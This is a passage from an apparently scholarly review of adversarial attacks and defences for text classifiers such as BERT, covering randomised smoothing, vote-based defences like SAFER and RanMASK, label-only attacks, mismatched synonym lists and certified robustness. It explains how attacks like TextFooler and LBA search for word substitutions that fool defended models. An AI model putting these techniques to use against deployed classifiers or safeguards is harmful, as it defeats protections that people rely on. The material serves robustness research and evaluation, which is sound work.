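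Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They studied randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on the label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10 and grouped the results into votes. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts when each vote used fresh noise, but stayed the same when the noise was fixed, because a repeated image always got the same label. The fixed version was more robust at every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies that the defence's designers used.

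The formula applies to one text at a time, so a tester cannot put a defence's overall error rate into it. If a defence has a 10 per cent error rate because it always mislabels the same texts, repeated tries gain nothing. Rusert and Srinivasan reclassified their finished IMDB texts 100 times, and BERT's accuracy never fell below 75 per cent. The overall score is therefore stable, but the published totals don't show how many reviews were misclassified at least once.

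Pooling helps against repeated tries when most rewrites get the right label. Suppose 30 per cent of a text's random rewrites get the wrong one. A defence that uses a single rewrite, like RSE, would almost certainly fail at least once in 20 tries. A majority vote over 25 rewrites would be wrong 1.75 per cent of the time, giving the attacker a 30 per cent chance of success in 20 tries. If 40 per cent of the rewrites got the wrong label, the attacker's chance would rise to 96 per cent. RS&V adds scores instead of counting votes, so its figures would differ, but pooling should have a similar effect.

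Sharad and colleagues had excluded this kind of attack from their definition of robustness. They let the attacker submit only one adversarial version of each image, so nobody can raise the success rate by sending the same image repeatedly. This rule keeps the count of broken images fair, but it also hides a weakness that deterministic defences do not have.

### Fixing the random draws

A defender can fix the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices, so that submitting the same input again doesn't produce new draws. Lucas and colleagues tested whether this makes image defences easier to attack by running gradient attacks on three defences, each with random noise and with fixed noise.

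Randomised smoothing was equally robust in both versions once each vote used about five noisy copies. The two versions of a second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image towards what is typical under its model, were almost equally robust. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to remove the added noise, had 88 per cent accuracy under attack with fresh noise but only 67 per cent with one fixed pattern. Its accuracy recovered to 83 per cent with two alternating patterns and fully with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the non-random parts of a defence. DiffPure's 21-point drop could mean that randomness gave real protection or that noise had hindered the original attack.

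The repeated-try formula applies to text unchanged because it depends only on probability. The finding that fixed versions are about equally robust may not carry over, because Lucas and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the network and its gradients, whereas most attacks in the text literature rely on queries. They acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against query-based attacks, and suggest that if such an attack became stronger once the seed was fixed, the randomness might have been hiding a weakness.

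A simple test of RS&V would be to fix the seed, re-run PWWS and TextFooler without averaging, and then submit the finished texts to the ordinary version with fresh draws. If accuracy stayed near 85 per cent with the seed fixed, noise would no longer be a likely explanation for the published scores. If accuracy fell in both versions, noise had been preventing the attacks from finding adversarial texts. If it fell only in the fixed version, the attacks had found texts that work only against those particular 25 draws. The published tests of RS&V and RSE do not include this experiment or measure how often a single text fools the classifier when submitted repeatedly.

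## Voting instead of averaging scores

RS&V adds up the scores of its 25 rewrites, so a small change in any one score changes the total. Other defences that classify many copies of a text count votes instead. Voting instead of adding scores can by itself raise a defence's measured accuracy by more than 45 points under a standard score-based attack.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proposed a voting defence that makes copies of the text using random synonyms. To build a word's substitution set, SAFER follows chains of synonyms and keeps up to 100 words whose GloVe vectors are closest to the original word's. Each copy replaces every word with a random member of that word's set. Ye and colleagues also train the classifier on such copies.

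*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which hides words instead of replacing them. In each copy of a text, it covers a random share of the words with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during pre-training, and the classifier trains on texts with the same share hidden. Some of an attacker's altered words are usually hidden in any one copy, and the rest are often too few to change the label. RanMASK needs no synonym list, so it can hide a typo as easily as a substituted word. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.

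### Five copies counted two ways

In an invented example, an attacker makes four swaps in a text with two possible labels. The defence classifies five copies each time, using the same random draws throughout.

| Text | Confidence in the correct label, copy by copy | Average | Votes for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.72 | 0.86 | 5 of 5 |
| One swap | 0.90, 0.85, 0.79, 0.74, 0.62 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 |
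| Two swaps | 0.82, 0.76, 0.70, 0.64, 0.53 | 0.69 | 5 of 5 |
| Three swaps | 0.71, 0.65, 0.58, 0.51, 0.40 | 0.57 | 4 of 5 |
| Four swaps | 0.60, 0.54, 0.46, 0.41, 0.29 | 0.46 | 2 of 5 |

The average drops by 8 points after the first swap, so an attacker who can see the average knows that the swap helped. The vote doesn't change until the third swap, when the weakest copy falls below 0.5.

TextFooler can do little when changing a word doesn't change the score. If no single deletion changes any of the five votes, every word gets an importance of zero and the ranking is arbitrary. If no candidate replacement for a word lowers the score, the attack keeps the original word. It can go through the whole text this way and fail, even though four swaps together would have flipped the label.

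A vote among 100 copies gives a finer scale than a vote among five, but only if the copies disagree. Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the predictions on 1,000 AG's News texts at the start of TextFooler's attack, where zero means that the copies were unanimous. SAFER averaged 0.006, which is about what would result if the copies were unanimous on nine texts in ten and one copy in 100 dissented on the tenth. RanMASK averaged 0.025 with 5 per cent of the words hidden and 0.587 with 90 per cent hidden, so an attacker gets much more information from the votes at the higher masking rate.

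### The measured difference

*Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark that limits how many words and queries each attack may use, compared voting with averaging scores on AG's News. Both defences used BERT, and the TextFooler attack could query the defended system. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Unaltered texts | Attacked, averaged scores | Attacked, votes | Gain from voting |
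|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single copy) | 94.5 | 19.1 | – | – |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 10.0 |

Voting reverses the ranking. RanMASK with 90 per cent of words hidden is the best of the three with averaged scores and the worst with votes. The version with 5 per cent hidden is almost a control, since it hides only about two words in a news item of average length. It beats plain BERT by 2.4 points with averaged scores, roughly as expected from so small a change, but appears to be a strong defence with votes.

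Some of these figures need caution because the benchmark may have mixed results from two setups. Its vote scores for SAFER and for RanMASK with 5 per cent hidden match, to the decimal, those published by Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's researchers. But in Zeng and colleagues' setup, plain BERT scored only 5.6 per cent, and SAFER had TextFooler's own synonym table, which the benchmark withheld. The pattern also holds in Zeng and colleagues' numbers alone, where voting raised SAFER from 26.1 to 78.6 per cent, RanMASK with 5 per cent hidden from 13.2 to 68.6, and RanMASK with 90 per cent hidden from 47.3 to 51.9.

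Voting did not help everywhere. On IMDB, with 30 per cent of the words hidden, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 23.5 per cent with averaged scores and 18.0 per cent with votes. The result under BERT-Attack was similar. The paper describes samples of 1,000 texts, but every accuracy it reports for IMDB is a multiple of half a per cent, which suggests a sample of 200. With so few texts, a gap of five points could be due to chance.

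*Searching for an Effective Defender* attributes the gain on AG's News to voting making score-based attacks harder. It recommends averaging scores to prove that a defence works, but accepts that voting will help in practice. Zeng and colleagues give the same advice. They add that a designer who looked only at votes could choose the wrong masking rate, and that SAFER's score would drop sharply under an attack that changes several words at a time, though they publish no figures for such an attack.

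This reading is probably right. Both versions run the same classifier on the same kind of copies, and they label a text differently only when a confident minority outweighs the majority. For example, if five copies give the correct label confidences of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10, the average is 0.37 and averaging picks the wrong label, while voting picks the correct one three to two. It is hard to see how such cases could account for 47 points.

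### An attacker who gets only the label

A reasonable objection to testing with averaged scores is that a company need not reveal them. If its system returns only the winning label, a real attacker never sees the averages, and a test that supplies them understates the protection. On this view, voting is a legitimate part of the defence, and the figure of 31.8 per cent for SAFER is too low.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the averaged figure as final, but it doesn't make the 78.6 reliable. An attacker who knows that the scores are useless will not choose TextFooler, so the appropriate test is a strong label-only attack. An attacker with a private copy of the defence could also search using averaged scores on the copy, then submit the finished texts to the voting system. Texts that only just flip the average may not flip the vote, so this attacker should make a few more swaps after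 the average flips.

Label-only attacks work in the opposite order to TextFooler. They first replace random words with synonyms, as many as it takes to flip the label. They then restore original words wherever the label stays wrong, and use the remaining queries to find replacements closer in meaning. Each query only has to show whether the text is still misclassified. A flat vote share should hinder this search much less, because the search makes its large change at the start and doesn't depend on a series of small improvements.

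Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, designed such an attack for small query budgets. Once LBA has a misclassified text, it repeatedly picks one of the changed words at random and proposes another synonym. It rates the proposed text $x'$ against the original $x$ by

$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x).$$

$A$ is higher for positions where earlier changes often coincided with a wrong label. $Q$ increases with closeness in meaning, correct grammar and fluency, and decreases with the number of changed words. LBA is more likely to query the classifier on a proposal the higher its rating is relative to the current text's. It drops the other proposals without a query.

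Guo and colleagues compared LBA with four earlier label-only attacks and with TextFooler. The table shows their results against an undefended BERT on AG's News.

| Queries allowed per text | Success, label-only attacks | Success, TextFooler | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 86.0% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 87.7% | 55.9% | 12.7% | 14.4% |

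All five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share a starting procedure. They differ in the quality of the finished texts, measured here by the share of words changed. With 100 queries, the best attack other than LBA changed 25.4 per cent of the words, and the oldest, HLA, changed 39.3 per cent.

The label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler, even though they have less information. TextFooler uses about one query per word to rank the words before it tries a single replacement, which takes up much of a budget of 100. It also rejects candidates that move the sentence too far from the original, whereas the label-only attacks start with a crude text and improve it later. Some of their successes are therefore doubtful. On short film reviews, with 100 queries allowed, ten volunteers gave LBA's texts the original label only 70.4 per cent of the time. On IMDB, with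 700 queries, the figure was 90.6 per cent.

Guo and colleagues' results still undermine the idea that an attacker without scores is nearly helpless, but they don't show how well voting works, because all the targets were undefended. The benchmark and the RanMASK paper tested voting defences only against score-based attacks, and Ye and colleagues ran TextFooler only on plain BERT. None of these four papers reports a label-only attack on a voting defence.

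The closest evidence is RS&V's high accuracy under HLA, but RS&V doesn't count votes, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that HLA is the weakest of the label-only attacks. Random draws also make the returned label unreliable when the vote is close, though with 100 copies this affects only a narrow range of splits. If only 40 per cent of a text's possible copies get the correct label in a two-label task, the vote is wrong about 97 per cent of the time, so an attacker needs only a modest majority of wrongly labelled copies.

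### What SAFER's certificate covers

SAFER and RanMASK can certify that no change of a specified kind to an individual text can alter the winning label, which no attack can establish. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that are both correctly labelled and certified. It is a lower bound on true robustness to those changes, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Computing certified accuracy doesn't require running an attack, so a weak search can't inflate it, and it doesn't depend on what the attacker can read.

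SAFER's certificate depends on overlap between substitution sets. Suppose an attacker replaces "clever" with "smart", and the two words' sets share 98 of their 100 members. Whichever word is in the text, SAFER replaces it with one of those 98 shared members 98 per cent of the time, so the swap can change at most 2 per cent of the votes.

Write $q_i$ for the smallest overlap between the set of word $i$ and the set of any synonym that the attacker may use for it. If the attacker may change every word, the vote share of any label can move by at most

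$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

Let $p_1$ be the share of votes for the correct label on the original text and $p_2$ the share for the runner-up. The certificate holds if

$$p_1 - p_2 - 2q_X > 0,$$

since the attacker could at worst take $q_X$ from one label and add it to the other. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 0.98 for each, $q_X$ is 0.18. A vote of 95 to 5 per cent passes easily, at $0.90 - 0.37 = 0.53$. With an overlap of 0.90, $q_X$ is 0.65 and even a unanimous vote fails.

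The method can work on long reviews because many overlaps are exactly 1. If a word's whole chain of synonyms has no more than 100 members, they all share one set, and swapping one for another has no effect. SEM's groups have nearly the same effect. Larger sets overlap more but damage the text. With a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave a certified accuracy of 65.6 per cent, sets of 100 gave 81.2, and sets of 1,000 gave 65.1 because accuracy on unaltered texts had fallen to 67.5.

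Nobody can classify every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues estimate the shares from 5,000 random ones and subtract an allowance for sampling error, about 0.05 with two labels. Each certificate then has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. With BERT, they certified 87.35 per cent of IMDB reviews against an attacker who may change every word. TextFooler had reduced the accuracy of their plain BERT from 91 to 20.1 per cent.

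SAFER's guarantee covers only synonyms on the defender's assumed list, which contains words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler's original minimum was 0.7, and BERT-Attack uses no such list. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, TextFooler reduced SAFER's accuracy on IMDB to 39.5 per cent. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the attacker had a different list and SAFER averaged its raw scores, while the published proof covers only votes.

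### What RanMASK's certificate covers

RanMASK's guarantee limits the number of altered words but not what the attacker writes in their place. Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker alters $d$. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \bigg/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

All other copies are identical before and after the attack, so their votes can't change. RanMASK certifies the text if

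$$p_1 - \beta\Delta > 0.5,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of correct votes, on the original text, among copies that show at least one of the positions the attacker will alter. Those are the only correct votes that the attack can take away.

If 90 per cent of the words in a 43-word news item are hidden, each copy shows 4 words. If the attacker alters five words, $\Delta$ is 0.40. With $p_1$ and $\beta$ both at 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.57 and the certificate holds. It also holds for six altered words, where the left-hand side is 0.51, but not for seven.

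The certificates published by Zeng and colleagues are somewhat weaker than strict guarantees because of how they set $\beta$. Its true value depends on which words the attacker changes. They found that its average over random positions was very close to $p_1$, so they used $p_1$ instead. But an attacker can choose the words that reveal the topic. Copies that show those words will have been correct more often than average, so the true $\beta$ will be higher than $p_1$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would make the guarantee strict. In the example, this reduces the number of certified words from six to five, so the loss need not be large.

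With 90 per cent of the words hidden, Zeng and colleagues certify more than half of AG's News texts against any change to five words, including misspellings. The guarantee can also cover insertions, but not deletions. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 91.1 per cent. On SST-2 they managed at most two words, and hiding enough words to achieve this reduced accuracy on unaltered texts from 92.4 to 83.3 per cent, because a short review may have only one or two words that express its sentiment.

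Many attacks change more than five words. In Jin and colleagues' test on AG's News, TextFooler changed 22 per cent of the words, which would be nine to ten words in an item of this length. When only 5 per cent of the words are hidden, each copy shows 41 of the 43, so a single altered word appears in 95 per cent of copies and even a unanimous vote can't be certified. This is the version of RanMASK that scored 68.6 per cent when TextFooler could see only the votes.

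## Defences trained on the attacker's own synonym set

RanMASK doesn't need a synonym list, but SAFER and several other defences need one, and their designers have often tested them against attacks that use the same list. The defence then trains on the same substitutions it will face. *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the benchmark that compared votes with averaged scores, also found that three such defences were 11 to 16 points less accurate under TextFooler when the attacker and defender used different lists.

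### The benchmark's rules

The benchmark covers eleven defences, all using BERT, on AG's News and IMDB. Its researchers tried five attacks on plain BERT and kept three of the strongest: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. They then ran each against every defended model on 1,000 test texts, under four limits.

| Limit on the attacker | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity between original and altered text | 0.84 | 0.84 |
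| Most synonyms per word | 50 | 50 |
| Largest share of words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Most queries | 50 per word, about 2,200 per text | 50 per word, about 10,400 per text |

The benchmark uses lists of 50 synonyms because longer lists hardly strengthened the attacks. The query limit seldom affected the three attacks tested. On AG's News, none averaged more than 662 queries per text against any defence. The genetic algorithm and the particle-swarm search did poorly within the limit in early trials, so the benchmark excludes them. All its scores therefore come from greedy, word-by-word searches.

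Where a defence needed a synonym list, the defenders got one built from plain GloVe vectors, while the attackers' list came from counter-fitted vectors. But 69.7 per cent of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73 per cent of the defenders' synonyms.

These figures give the percentage of the defender's synonyms that are also on the attacker's list. The percentage of the attacker's synonyms that the defender has covered would be more useful, but the benchmark doesn't report it. Suppose the defender lists 8 synonyms for a word and the attacker lists 50. If 73 per cent of the defender's synonyms are on the attacker's list, the two lists share about 6 words, and the defender has prepared for only about 12 per cent of the attacker's options.

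### Training on the region around a word

Two of the defences, DNE and ASCC, train on mixtures of synonyms as well as on the synonyms themselves. The vectors of a word and its synonyms mark out a region called their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of them:

$$v = \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \beta_j = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th word in the set. Giving all the weight to one word produces that word's own vector, so the region includes every substitution in the set. If the classifier gives the right label for every combination of points in the regions of a text's words, no combination of listed synonyms can fool it. Training can only encourage this, because there are too many combinations to check.

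Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced DNE in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. DNE draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. One setting controls whether most of the weight falls on a single word or spreads evenly. From each random point, DNE takes several small steps that raise the classifier's error without leaving the region, and it trains on all the points along the way. At prediction time, it makes 16 random copies of the text the same way and averages their confidence scores, giving more weight to the more confident copies.

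When an attacker replaces "clever" with "smart", DNE mixes the synonyms of "smart" instead, and some of these may not be synonyms of "clever". DNE therefore also trains on synonyms of synonyms, with lower weights. When Zhou and colleagues left this step out on IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack fell from 75.4 to 30.4 per cent.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced ASCC, which searches the region for the point that most changes the classifier's prediction and trains on that. The worst point may be a blend of many words that no attacker could type, so ASCC subtracts a penalty based on the entropy of the weights,

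$$H = -\sum_j \beta_j \log \beta_j,$$

which is zero when one word has all the weight. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6 to 75.7 per cent. ASCC draws no random copies at prediction time.

Both teams took their synonyms from the list that Alzantot and colleagues had built for the genetic attack, which gives each word its eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours. Both then tested their defences against that same attack. On IMDB, DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy under the attack from 0.0 to 77.2 per cent. ASCC raised another LSTM's accuracy from 1.0 to 79.0 per cent, but in that test a language model also filtered out substitutes that did not suit the sentence. Dong and colleagues say they used the list to make their results comparable with earlier work, and they leave how to build such a list to future research.

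Dong and colleagues also tested ASCC on BERT, where accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack rose from 16.4 to 70.2 per cent. In the benchmark, ASCC on BERT scored only 19.4 per cent on IMDB under TextFooler. The different synonym lists are one possible reason for the gap, but the attacks also differed, and TextFooler could choose from up to 50 candidates per word. The benchmark's version of ASCC had probably also given up less accuracy for robustness, since it kept 87.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered reviews, compared with 77.5 per cent for Dong and colleagues' version.

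### The same defences with and without the attacker's list

The benchmark isolates the effect of the lists better by training SAFER, DNE and ASCC twice on AG's News, once with the defenders' GloVe list and once with the attackers' own. Where these defences classify several copies of a text, they average the copies' scores. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. Plain BERT scored 19.1 under TextFooler and 23.5 under TextBugger, and the "gain lost" columns show how much of the improvement over plain BERT disappears when the lists differ.

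| Defence | TextFooler, same list | TextFooler, different lists | Gain lost | TextBugger, same list | TextBugger, different lists | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 54% | 55.4 | 41.2 | 45% |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 63% | 42.2 | 28.2 | 75% |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 54% | 44.2 | 37.0 | 35% |

The choice of list also changes the ranking. RanMASK, which uses no synonym list, scored 37.9 per cent under TextFooler. All three defences beat it when they trained on the attacker's list and fell behind it otherwise. FreeLB++, the benchmark's own proposal, scored 51.5 per cent and beat them either way. It trains on word vectors shifted in the direction that raises the classifier's error, so it needs no list either.

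Part of the loss may come from the quality of the GloVe list. Plain GloVe vectors often place antonyms close together, and counter-fitting corrects this, so a defender who switches to the attacker's list gets better synonyms as well as matching ones. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 0.5 to 0.9 points higher with the GloVe list, so its bad synonyms can't have hurt accuracy on those texts much. A cleaner experiment would give the two sides lists of similar quality from different sources, such as WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors, and swap them.

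### Two kinds of ignorance

In the benchmark's main test, the defender does not know the attacker's list, which makes the test harder for the defence. The published test of SEM was easier for the defence because the attacker did not know the defender's table. The two tests are easy to confuse, since researchers can describe either as having a hidden synonym set.

Write $A$ for the replacements that an attack may try for a given word and $D$ for those that the defence has prepared for. The difference between them,

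$$A \setminus D,$$

contains the words that are in $A$ but not in $D$. These are the attacker's best chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defence has prepared for "smart", "shrewd" and "bright" as replacements for "clever".

| Test | What the attacker tries | Words the defence has not prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| The defender copies the attacker's list | smart, shrewd, bright | None |
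| The attacker draws on the defender's source without seeing the table | smart, bright | None |
| The lists come from different sources | smart, slick, canny | slick, canny |
| The attacker knows the defender's list | Any acceptable synonym, starting with those outside the list | slick, canny and any others |

The tests of DNE and ASCC mislead in the same way as the test of SEM. DNE and ASCC had a matched set because they trained on the genetic attack's synonym list. SEM had a hidden set, but the attackers drew their candidates from the same vectors used to build SEM's table. In both cases $A \setminus D$ is empty or nearly so, and the attacker keeps trying substitutions that the defence already handles. The tests therefore measure how well the defence copes with synonyms in $D$, but not with synonyms outside it, such as "slick".

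Training on the attacker's synonym set inflates the measured robustness of DNE and ASCC less than that of SEM. SEM completely cancels the effect of a swap within a synonym group, whereas DNE and ASCC train on a region, which only makes errors there less common. TextFooler still reduced DNE's accuracy to 44.9 per cent when DNE had trained on TextFooler's synonym list.

### What hiding the attacker's list leaves untested

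The benchmark paper recommends reporting a defence's accuracy when it has no access to the attacker's synonyms, because a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. This is good advice, and following it would have lowered many published scores. But it addresses only what the defender can access. The benchmark's attackers had no access to the defenders' lists either, so they could find a gap in $D$ only by trying words that happened to be on their own list.

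An attacker who knew that DNE had trained on GloVe neighbours could do better by first trying synonyms that are far from the original word in GloVe, so DNE's 28.7 per cent is still an upper bound on its accuracy against an informed attacker. GloVe is public, so the defender's list is no more secret than SEM's table.

The rule is also hard to enforce. Counter-fitted vectors are public and most attacks use them, so a designer who wants a good synonym list will probably choose them without looking at any particular attack. The defence and the attack would then have matching synonym sets again without anyone breaking the rule.

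Testing with several lists from different sources avoids this problem. The benchmark already includes one such test, BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from BERT. Under this attack on AG's News, plain BERT scored 27.2 per cent. Among the defences trained with the GloVe list, DNE scored 42.4, SAFER 39.3 and ASCC 32.7, so training on one list gives some protection against words from another source. The benchmark reports its three attacks separately, so it doesn't show how many texts survived all of them.

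The benchmark may also understate how well these defences can work, because it gave each one a single list chosen by the researchers, while a real defender could merge several public lists. Merging would shrink $A \setminus D$ without requiring any knowledge of the attacker, though larger sets also make the classifier's task harder.

### What an interval certificate covers

Some defences can prove that no combination of listed synonyms will change a label. SAFER does this by counting votes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bound propagation, which follows the whole range of possible inputs through the network in one pass.

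For each word, the method takes the vectors of all its permitted replacements and finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains every permitted vector. The method then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could produce. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted combination of replacements can change the prediction.

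An invented example uses one word, two-dimensional vectors $(x, y)$, and a classifier that predicts "positive" when $2x - y - 0.5 > 0$.

| Word | $x$ | $y$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| smart | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| bright | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| slick | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

If the declared set is "clever", "smart" and "bright", the box runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in $x$ and from 0.1 to 0.4 in $y$. The lowest score in the box is $2(0.5) - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the certificate holds. The bound is slightly pessimistic, because no word is at that corner and the lowest score among the three words is 0.3.

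The classifier gives "slick" the wrong label, but this does not contradict the certificate, which covers only vectors inside the box. The vector for "slick" lies outside it. If the defender adds "slick" to the declared set without changing the classifier, the box stretches to 0.2 in $x$, the lowest score falls to −0.5 and the certificate fails.

In an ordinarily trained deep network, the boxes quickly become too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the worst-case loss within the bounds small. On IMDB, this raised the certified accuracy of a convolutional network from 0.1 to 74.2 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89 to 81 per cent. The genetic attack reduced accuracy to 75.0 per cent, less than a point above the certified figure, which leaves little doubt about the network's true robustness to the declared set. Certifying 1,000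 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours to attack them.

The declared set was again the genetic attack's list of up to eight neighbours per word, and a language model removed replacements that did not suit the sentence. Jia and colleagues state that the guarantee applies within "some known perturbation neighborhood". Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbours, so the guarantee covers only attacks that leave those words unchanged.

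Even a small change to the substitution set can affect measured accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used this method as a baseline for DNE and ran the genetic attack with and without a language-model filter. The convolutional network's accuracy was 75.0 per cent with the filter and 70.9 per cent without it. The second figure is below the certified accuracy of 74.2 per cent, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same substitution set, model and reviews. The models may have differed slightly, but the most likely reason is that the attack could use words excluded from the certified set.

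A narrow substitution set can inflate certified accuracy, although a weak attack can't. But widening the set can group words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating all linked neighbours as one word, including synonyms of synonyms. One group would have contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Whether the substitutions keep the meaning

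Defenders resist ever-larger synonym lists because some substitutions change a text's meaning. If an attack changes the correct label by replacing "good" with "terrible", a classifier that changes its prediction has made no mistake. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that most published attacks have this kind of fault. They estimate that 96 to 99 per cent of the successful attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning. If so, giving an attacker more synonyms may mostly add invalid texts, and a defence's failures on those texts matter little.

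"BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification" tested TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG's News and Yelp reviews. For each attack, paid judges saw 100 substitutions, each in a short stretch of the surrounding text, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average score was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The valid share was 24 per cent for TextFooler, 13 per cent for PWWS, 7 per cent for BERT-Attack and 3 per cent for BAE.

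The judges did not rate whole adversarial texts. Hauser and colleagues instead count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid, and assume that the substitutions are independent. If a share $q$ of substitutions is valid and a share $p(i)$ of successful attacks changes $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24 per cent chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4 per cent chance. The average chance across attacks is about 4 per cent for TextFooler and 1 per cent for BAE.

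That result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If acceptable substitutions tend to occur in the same texts, more attacks will be valid than the formula suggests. In the extreme case where 24 per cent of texts contain only valid changes and the rest contain none, 24 per cent of attacks are valid, rather than 4 per cent. Hauser and colleagues expect the formula to overestimate the share of valid attacks instead, since judges may be harsher on a sentence with several changes, but they did not test this on complete texts.

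Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) did ask about complete texts in *Elephant in the Room* and got a very different answer. They used TextFooler to reduce an LSTM's accuracy on short Yelp reviews from 96.8 to 73.6 per cent. Judges called 74 per cent of a sample of the altered reviews good paraphrases. They gave 69 per cent of the sample the original sentiment and 21 per cent the opposite one, and could not decide on the rest. For unaltered reviews, their judgement matched the original sentiment in 86 per cent of cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they tested "cheat" to some extent by changing the real sentiment, although TextFooler was the best of those that their judges rated.

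The two results differ partly because the questions differ. Hauser and colleagues highlighted each changed word because they think judges overlook small changes when they see two long texts. Their standard may also be stricter than a classifier's task requires. Replacing "coach" with "player" in a football report changes the meaning, but the correct topic is still sport. The relevant test for a classifier is whether the correct label stayed the same. By that standard, Xu and colleagues' figures suggest that a substantial minority of TextFooler's successes are invalid, rather than nearly all of them.

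### Setting the limits before comparing defences

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the limits on an attack strongly affect its success. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two synonym attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that 38 per cent of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits to protect meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

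Hauser and colleagues found much the same with TextFooler. TextFooler normally compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. Run this way, it succeeded on 85.0 per cent of AG's News texts and 90.5 per cent of Yelp reviews. They changed it to compare every version with the original text and then raised the minimum similarities. The table gives its success rate against undefended BERT.

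| Lowest word similarity | Lowest sentence similarity | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Under the strictest limits, plain BERT would be roughly 87 per cent accurate under attack on AG's News. No defence came near that figure under the benchmark's looser limits. A team that tightens the limits while adding a defence could credit the defence with an improvement that came almost entirely from the tighter limits.

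Hauser and colleagues' objection is therefore a reason to settle what counts as a valid change before comparing defences, but it does not justify testing a defence only on its own list. As in the tests of a hidden set, the tester should set the limits on valid changes without looking at either side's list. Once the limits are public, neither side needs to hide anything, because the defender may train on any permitted word and the attacker may try any of them. If the limits allowed only the eight neighbours in Jia and colleagues' declared set, their certificate would cover every permitted substitution.

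The limits on replacements also have to apply during the search. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label for 600 of 1,000 texts, and judges later reject 400 of the altered versions. Some of those 400 texts probably have valid adversarial versions that the attack missed because it stopped at the first version that worked. The tester should therefore rerun the attack with invalid replacements excluded from the start, rather than count all 400 texts as safe.

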